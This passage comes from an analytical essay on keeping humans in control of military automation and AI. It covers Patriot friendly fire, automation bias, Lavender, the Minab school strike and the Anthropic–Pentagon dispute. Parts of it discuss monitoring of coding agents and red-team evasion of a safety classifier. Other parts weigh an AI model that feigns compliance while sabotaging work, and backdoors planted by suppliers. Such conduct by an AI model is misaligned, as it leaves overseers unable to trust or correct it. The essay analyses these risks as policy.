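Commanders then put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing, but left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the supposed missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

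The officer had the authority to stop the engagement but either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. Over Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

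Patriot stopped, or very probably stopped, all nine missiles it was sent to stop. But according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, two of its 11 engagements in the war (18%) were friendly fire.

Simple advice about trust looks useless after these two episodes, because trusting the machine might have saved flight 655 but helped to destroy the Tornado. Both crews needed a quick check that did not depend on what they already believed. The Vincennes crew could have read the altitude on a console, and the Patriot crew could have waited a little or asked someone with a wider view.

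People also make such mistakes without automation. In 2009, Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan whose snipers, machine-gunners and radio intercepts all pointed to the same enemy position. These sources were mistaken. Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) still argues that people should make lethal decisions in close combat, with AI helping to flag contradictions.

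### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, Fogarty recommended letting the large display show altitude and making the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also wanted exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners, so that crews could practise telling airliners from hostile aircraft. Crowe added that the display should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These recommendations are better than telling a crew to be more careful, because each one makes a specific error harder to make.

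The first change to Patriot came after the F/A-18 incident, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule prevented another mistaken shot, but it practically took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

Training changed more slowly. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on how 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. Trainees later practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classifications. But according to Hawley, the Army did not lengthen training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar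 errors kept appearing in tests when events did not follow the script.

Hawley has a stake in this account, since he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system too readily. The board called for more operator control, with new software and displays as well as training.

### An experiment in nine countries

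Accidents cannot show how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the occasions when trusting the machine worked. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had only seven or ten seconds and the aircraft was partly or fully obscured.

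In most of these rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

Participants switched after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are more balanced.

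Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong followed the AI more than 25% of the time, and how well tested it supposedly was made little difference. People with perfect practice scores followed it about 20% of the time if it was supposedly well tested and 16% if it was not. This suggests that operators who can do the job themselves are better at adjusting their trust to the quality of the machine.

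The experiment is weaker evidence about bias than its size suggests. Switching to follow correct advice is not an error, and the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so following almost any adviser was defensible. Very few people were at the expert end of the scale (25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly), so the drop to 16% depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

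A more direct measure counts only switches between right and wrong answers. Among people with poor practice scores, the share of these switches that went from wrong to right after AI advice was higher for those with more background in AI, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. That supports teaching operators about AI, though none of this tested soldiers in combat.

### Sixty recommendations an hour

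Even a skilled operator needs time to check a machine's recommendations. Suppose a planning tool produces 60 recommendations an hour, and a proper check of each takes three minutes. That is 180 minutes of work every hour, enough for three full-time reviewers. A single reviewer has only one minute for each. A reviewer who takes the full three minutes checks 20 an hour and leaves 40 unchecked, so the backlog after an eight-hour shift is 320.

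Three reviewers are still too few in practice, because they have no spare time to catch up when several recommendations arrive together or one takes longer than usual. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, the queue for three reviewers grows without limit. With four, a recommendation waits about a minute and a half on average before anyone looks at it. With five, the wait falls to about 20 seconds.

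Commanders can also slow the tool down or review only the recommendations that could do serious harm. If they triple its output without adding staff, they cannot claim the same level of oversight. The same arithmetic applies to the AI-assisted targeting reported in Gaza and Iran, where the time each reviewer had is one of the main points in dispute.

### Jamming and the last kilometre

In Ukraine, the operator often cannot reach the weapon at all. A small attack drone flies away from its pilot and towards the enemy's jammers, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is ten kilometres from a target with a jammer beside it, and the pilot and jammer transmit with equal power in open air. When the drone is one kilometre from the target and nine from the pilot, the jamming reaches it 81 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. Hills and buildings weaken the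 pilot's signal further as the drone descends.

Some Ukrainian drones let the pilot choose a target while the link still works, then software tracks the target and steers the drone toward it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that this guidance raises hit rates from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

An army needs an average of almost seven drones for each hit at a 15% hit rate, and between one and two at 75%. Bondar's figures are estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, but even half that gain would matter to an army short of pilots.

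Under the Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost links, such a drone could still count as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. But the pilot can't change that decision during the last kilometre. At 100 kilometres an hour, that distance takes 36 seconds, long enough for a soldier to surrender or a civilian car to pull up.

Armies can sometimes avoid that loss despite jamming. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones steered through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but while it holds, the pilot can call off the attack until the last moment.

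### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Software companies have been using their own version of Patriot's two modes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally needed its user's permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

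Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on human supervision with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

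An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over time. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their reviews to the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers' own work was also not at risk, which may have made them careless. Still, those weaknesses don't easily explain such a large gap, and Hawley's account of vigilance would predict the decline over a session. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for most individual and team users, who now mostly intervene by exception.

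The military lessons about workload and training apply well to supervising AI. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People seem to think more carefully about a few substantial decisions than about hundreds of small ones, although most requests are probably harmless and people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Employers could also insert fake dangers into ordinary work, as airport security services do with images of weapons, to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch.

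The authority to stop a system also carries over to AI oversight, provided that the authority is real. A reviewer needs to know which processes a stop command will halt, including any subagents, and must not be punished for stopping them over a false alarm. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" had authority but did not know what the command would do.

People supervising software often have more time to decide. Software agents can pause for approval in cases where weapons cannot, because waiting usually delays a programmer by only a few minutes but could kill a Patriot crew. This advantage shrinks when agents work in a military headquarters, where Richard and colleagues expect them to give supervisors less time to intervene and more work to do.

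Military training is the hardest part to transfer because a weapons operator usually supervises a much narrower task than someone supervising an AI agent. A Patriot operator mainly has to judge whether a track is hostile, using a known set of clues such as speed, height and identification codes. Someone supervising an agent may have to judge a database command, then a change to access rights, then an email to a customer, and no course can cover every such case.

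That makes automated reviewers attractive, but they miss things too. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Since Anthropic's testers let through 86% of dangerous commands, that advice will help only if reviewers have few such decisions to make, understand the system and have time to check.

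## When does a commander's control fail to protect civilians?

Even a careful reviewer stops only what the rules count as a mistake. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense judges American weapons by their "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property), but only when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

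Harm within those limits is not a control failure. Suppose a commander expects a strike on a headquarters to kill two people in the house next door, lawfully orders it anyway, and they die. The weapon and its crew carried out the strike as the commander intended. This standard makes sense for engineers, who can fix a guidance system but not a decision to accept two deaths. It also means that a force could eliminate unintended engagements and still kill many civilians.

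Armed forces write their own rules of engagement, and commanders set their own intent. They can make these limits stricter than the law of war requires and later loosen them, so only the law is sure to stay the same when a commander's priorities change.

### What the law requires

The main duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party, but lawyers widely treat the treaty's targeting provisions as customary law, which binds every state. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains how those provisions apply to a strike.

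Under the duty of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that becomes a school therefore loses that status, even if an old map still marks it as a barracks. When in doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, attackers must presume it is civilian.

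Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law sets no fixed ratio between the two, so two expected deaths might be acceptable for destroying a headquarters but plainly excessive for killing one sentry. Lawyers judge the decision by what the attacker could reasonably expect, so the actual outcome does not determine whether the attack was lawful.

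Precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Controllability helps directly with that last duty, because nobody can call off a weapon that accepts no commands. How much checking is feasible depends on the time and information available. A crew under missile attack can check much less than a staff choosing fixed targets months before a war.

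The United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, even if that belief is wrong. War crimes generally require intent, so a negligent strike can break the law of war without being a war crime.

Before using a new weapon, parties to Protocol I must also decide whether the law would forbid it in some or all circumstances. The American directive similarly requires lawyers to review each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the department acquires or modifies, in addition to the approval by senior officials. The lawyers consider, for example, whether troops can aim the weapon at a specific military objective and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. An accurate cruise missile passes easily, but lawyers cannot know during the review whether someone will later give it the wrong coordinates. Software that only suggests targets may not count as a weapon.

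### A hypothetical campaign

In a hypothetical example, an air force carries out 1,000 strikes. Of these, 970 hit their intended targets and kill two civilians each, which is within the accepted limit. The other 30 miss and kill ten civilians each.

| Campaign | Strikes | Deaths within the limit | Deaths from misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1,000 | 1,940 | 300 | 2,240 |
| Perfect control | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
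| Perfect control and half as many strikes again | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| The original misses, but one death per accurate strike | 1,000 | 970 | 300 | 1,270 |

Perfect control prevents 240 deaths, about 11% of the total, but this gain disappears if the air force carries out more than 1,120 strikes, an increase of only 12%. Halving the deaths in accurate strikes would save 970 lives without improving the weapon, though commanders would have to pass up some targets or wait for people to leave.

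Better control could lead to more strikes because commanders who trust a weapon may use it near civilians where they once would have held back. Software that prepares targets in minutes also removes a practical limit on how many targets there are. Neither effect is certain. Extra strikes might replace cruder artillery or shorten the war, and the table leaves out both possibilities.

American bombing in Afghanistan followed a similar pattern. The US Air Force reported that it and its allies released about 1,300 weapons in 2016 and about 7,400 in 2018. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed about 130 civilian deaths to international air strikes in 2016 and about 390 in 2018. Deaths per weapon fell by more than 40%, but total deaths tripled. Washington had chosen to step up the war and loosen its rules, so improved control did not cause the increase. Both counts are rough, but they show that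 more civilians can die even when the error rate falls.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegations about military AI and the acceptance of civilian deaths come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

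| Subject | What the officers alleged | What the Israeli army replied |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | It marks people as suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
| Human review | Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person, often only confirming that he was male | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Mistakes | A check of several hundred names found about 10% wrong, and the army went ahead | The army does not use AI to identify or predict who is a terrorist |
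| Civilian deaths | The army accepted 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and over 100 for some senior commanders | Officers assess proportionality separately for each strike |

The army thus confirms that the database exists but disputes how officers used it. Its reply about AI is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by a colonel in Israeli signals intelligence, which the Guardian reported in 2024. The colonel described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups by their similarity to known ones. He also insisted that people, not software, made the decisions.

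The evidence is stronger that the army raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept. Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues at the New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. They had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed military records. The army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said it followed the law.

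Nobody outside the army can verify the review times or the error rate, but if the officers' figures are right, the review was close to worthless. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants, though the army may not have attacked them all. Confirming that a target was male would catch almost none of these mistakes. The officers said that Lavender confused militants with, among others, police, rescue workers and men who shared a militant's name, and most of them would pass that check.

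According to the officers, commanders remained in control of the system. They knew its approximate error rate, had chosen the casualty limit and could have stopped using it at any time. The legal problem would be the choices they made. A 20-second check is very hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible to verify a target, and a standard allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant looks like a substitute for weighing each strike. Both criticisms depend on allegations that the army denies.

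### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons. Just Security puts the dead at 165 or more. According to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Other counts are lower, at more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

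The building's history is fairly well established. It once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up separating the school from the base, the watchtowers disappeared, and the school gained its own entrances and a painted sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the school as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used those records to prepare the strike without checking them against recent images.

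A preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault, according to The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The Associated Press (2026) noted in July, four months later, that the government had still not formally accepted blame. President Trump first attributed the strike to Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles, and later doubted that any report could be conclusive. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, told a House committee in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Even if the base was active, the pupils were civilians, and the planners had to take them into account.

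Several reports suggest that people had a chance to correct the record. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter stating that an analyst had questioned the target as early as 2019 but officials kept revalidating it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found that an analyst's note had been missed and that computer systems did not exchange information. Cohen's sources told him that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was severely outdated, for "expediency" at the start of the war.

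Those accounts have different legal consequences. An officer who never saw the note may have made an honest mistake within a bad system. A commander who knowingly skipped a warning is in a weaker legal position, although a warning about old data is less specific than a warning that a building is a school. Just Security describes dereliction of duty under US military law as the most realistic criminal charge, because it does not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school.

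### What AI had to do with it

Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that US officials confirmed American forces used AI in the campaign to process intelligence and help analysts identify possible targets. The main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude. Maven combines sources such as satellite images and radar and can propose targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not show that the school was one of them.

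In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error behind the deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a similar view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the base had come from a list of fixed targets that people had built up over decades, whereas the military was using AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. But by September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the error, along with old intelligence and images.

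These accounts can both be true. AI could have passed the error into the strike plan without creating it, and automation bias might have led people to assume that an old record had been checked recently. Until the Pentagon publishes the investigation, outsiders can't tell what the software displayed or how much anyone relied on it. AI could also have helped catch the error. Albergotti describes image-comparison software that reviewers could have requested if something looked wrong, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

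The speed of target selection is a poor explanation for this particular mistake, since the base was a fixed target that analysts had known about for years. Defense One (2026) argued in March that this speed had overwhelmed the people who verify targets, and *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that American forces made 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of the war. But if comparing old and new images takes an hour per target, 63 analysts on eight-hour shifts could keep up with 500 strikes a day, and they could have done most of the work before the war.

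A target list gradually becomes more dangerous to civilians as its records age. If half a percent of the listed sites become civilian each year, about 10 of every 1,000 entries are wrong after two years and about 49 after ten. An expiry date on each entry would force somebody to recheck it.

Cooper has said that a person always makes the final decision on what to strike. That may have been true at Minab, but a human decision would not have helped if the person saw only the same outdated record. The US Navy's current Tomahawks can change targets in flight, but nobody would redirect a missile from a target they believed was correct. A weapons tester would have recorded the strike as a hit. The directive's definition is also hard to apply, because commanders apparently meant to strike the building but not the children inside it.

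The military may have had one later chance to limit the harm, because missiles hit the compound three times. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second strike hit that room. If the military programmed all three missiles in advance, nobody reassessed the target between strikes. Just Security treats whether anyone did so as a separate question about precaution, and investigators have not publicly answered it.

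An outside officer submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. Cohen's sources said that a fuller intelligence review, which normally follows a notable strike, had not begun by early July. A US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November elections.

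### Cuts to civilian protection

The Pentagon had created a programme to find errors like these before a strike and learn from them afterwards. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm followed deadly mistakes in Syria and Afghanistan. A 2023 instruction set rules for assessing harm, publishing information about it every quarter and responding to survivors, for example with condolence payments or medical care. The department also opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

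In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection program. He had first consulted the country's top commanders, and senior officers advised him to keep it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the work was gone. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. In a letter released by Senator Luján's office (2026), senators wrote that the department had also removed civilian harm specialists from the teams that develop targets.

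Reporting harm also became harder. After American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, the monitoring group Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to deal with it (The Intercept, 2026). In June, the Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026) barred officials from citing as authoritative any figures from designated terrorist organisations or government bodies they control. The rule implements a 2024 law and has a reasonable purpose, since adversaries do inflate casualty figures. But officials who lack credible figures of their own are also barred from estimating, so a command with one specialist will often have nothing to report.

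Much of the policy is still formally in place. The 2023 instruction remains in force, and officials cannot close the centre without Congress. But *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that in May the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had not fully implemented any of the plan's 11 objectives and might be breaking a policy that federal law requires. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the inspector general credited the department with real progress until February 2025.

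Some commanders, however, have stressed the duty to protect civilians. In a memo dated 26 May, Cooper told his forces that obeying the law of armed conflict is "not a constraint on our lethality", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Defense One reported in August that the programme might be partly restored because of the backlash.

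Thompson and colleagues cite CNN's sources, who thought civilian harm teams left short-staffed by the cuts had probably contributed to the mistake at Minab. That is plausible, because a specialist on the target team might have asked what the building was now used for. But the school had stayed on the list from 2022 to early 2025, while the programme was growing, so more staff would have improved the odds of finding the mistake without guaranteeing it.

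### The case that control protects civilians

Many officers and lawyers think better control is still among the most useful protections civilians have. The US government made this argument in a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. Automated guidance can put a weapon closer to its target, so a smaller warhead is enough. A munition that has missed can disarm itself instead of staying live in a field. Software can warn commanders that civilians are nearby, and a force that risks machines instead of soldiers can wait longer before it fires.

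The hypothetical campaign partly supports this. Perfect control saves 240 people in it if the number of strikes and the accepted limit stay the same. It saves more where misses are common or weapons fall in crowded places.

Commanders have also used control to reduce harm. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who led NATO forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses. UN monitors counted 359 civilian deaths from air attacks that year and 171 in 2010, even though the number of foreign troops was growing. Other things changed as well, so the order may not explain the whole drop, but it would have achieved little if aircrews had not reliably obeyed it.

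AI may also find errors that people miss. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school in Minab, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Software could run such a search on every target the night before a strike, at little cost. CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. There are no published results yet. Automated searches could also do harm if officers treat finding nothing as proof that a building has no civilians in it.

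People make deadly mistakes without AI. In August 2021, an American strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets. Lawfare cites this strike and argues that the Pentagon's own practices are a bigger problem than AI.

Records help after a strike if somebody uses them. In 2026 the Dutch defence ministry disclosed that it had investigated its 2016 bombing of a university building in Mosul, Iraq, and had offered victims an apology and compensation. Thompson and colleagues present this as part of a wider Dutch reform that includes regular public reports on civilian harm. The United States has published much less about Minab, although it presumably has far more data on it than the Dutch had on Mosul.

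Commanders with precise weapons and reliable records can protect civilians better than commanders without them, if they want to and their superiors reward it. The cuts at the Pentagon suggest that these conditions may not hold.

### Limits that do not depend on the commander

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants states to agree on some limits in advance. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people.

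It proposes limits on how armed forces use the remaining weapons. These should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles, and operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, within limits on time, area and scale. A person must be able to supervise the weapon and step in or switch it off in time. A Phalanx gun defending a warship at sea could probably meet these conditions, but a drone that hunts soldiers through a town could not.

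The Red Cross is stricter than the United States on two points. American policy lets officials approve an autonomous weapon that targets people. It also requires every autonomous weapon to have clear procedures for switching off its functions, but only supervised ones must let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Red Cross reasons that the legal duties belong to people, and that a user who does not know what a weapon will strike, or when, cannot judge whether the attack is proportionate. Governments that oppose a ban reply that a machine might sometimes distinguish combatants from civilians better than a frightened young soldier would. They may be right, but showing this would require realistic tests against an enemy who tries to confuse the machine.

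In 2023 the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to start developing international rules on these weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the conference left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

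The Geneva process works by consensus, so either country could block a text. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s, but the states that build the most autonomous weapons might not join. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover systems such as Maven and Lavender. The Pentagon and the Israeli army say that a person approves each target, and software that only advises that person falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

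## Who should a military AI obey, and should it ever refuse?

Unlike a missile, a language model can refuse an order. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and the models usually still do so when armed forces buy them. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse certain orders, but nobody has settled whether software that does part of a soldier's job should refuse them too.

### One order and four authorities

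Suppose an intelligence officer at an army base in the United States orders an AI agent to use purchased phone-location data to identify everyone at last weekend's protest outside the gate and list their home addresses.

| Source of instruction | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The operator | Produce the full list tonight |
| The chain of command | The base commander asked only about threats of violence |
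| The developer | Its usage policy bans mass surveillance of Americans |
| The law | Buying the data may be legal, but the Privacy Act restricts federal records of how people use their right to protest |

If the agent obeys the officer, it goes beyond what the commander asked for. It could avoid that by checking with the commander. Even if the commander approves the wider search, the developer's rule still forbids it, and lawyers could argue about whether the law also forbids it.

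Military law ranks three of these authorities. Operators answer to the chain of command, whose orders bind them only if lawful. NSPM-11 reflects this limit by defining the chain of command as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective". The developer has no place in that ranking, but its training shaped the agent's behaviour before any officer gave the agent an instruction.

### Why one side's safeguard is the other's loss of control

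A developer cannot supervise every use of its model, least of all on a classified network. It doesn't know whether the user is an authorised officer, an insider exceeding his authority or a thief. Developers see refusals trained into the model as a safeguard because they offer some protection in all three cases.

A commander may see the same refusal as equipment failure. It can come without warning in the middle of an operation, because of a rule that someone outside the chain of command wrote. The commander also cannot court-martial a model, whereas a soldier who refuses an order has to justify the refusal and may face trial.

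The commander has lost obedience, which is only one kind of control. If a model openly declines and then waits, people can still see what it did, use another tool or switch it off. A model that pretends to comply but does the work badly is much more dangerous, because its operators don't know they need to correct it. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude similarly states that the model may object openly but should not deceive or sabotage the people it works for.

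### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the best-known dispute over these questions. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

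In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has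 not caught up with AI.

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and argued that decisions about them belong to the commander in chief and the American people. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits only if the Pentagon called them in real time for permission. Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions. It said its exceptions covered broad areas of use and did not give it a say in particular operations.

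The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the excluded uses. Its spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This narrows the dispute but does not end it, because Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons and Amodei believes that buying personal data, the example he gives, is legal. "All lawful uses" therefore covers more than the spokesman's assurance suggests, and the Pentagon could later change its position.

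On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to meet defence needs. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

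### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged two designations under two different laws, and lost one case after winning the other.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not an open dispute about contract terms. She also held that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

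Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. According to her order, Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not, because it hands over a fixed model and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Its usage policy was only a contractual limit. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

That fear has some basis, because the intelligence agencies' TrojAI programme found that a supplier can plant behaviour that ordinary tests miss. But this is true of every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, and Lin found no articulable reason to think the company would turn to sabotage.

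On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, accepting distrust of Anthropic as sufficient reason to label it a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block uses the department considered authorised. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority also thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

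Henderson has the better argument about what sabotage means, since a supplier that states its limits in advance lets the customer go elsewhere. The majority's view is easier to defend as caution than as a reading of "sabotage". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those concerns call for care with any frontier model, so they do little to justify singling out Anthropic.

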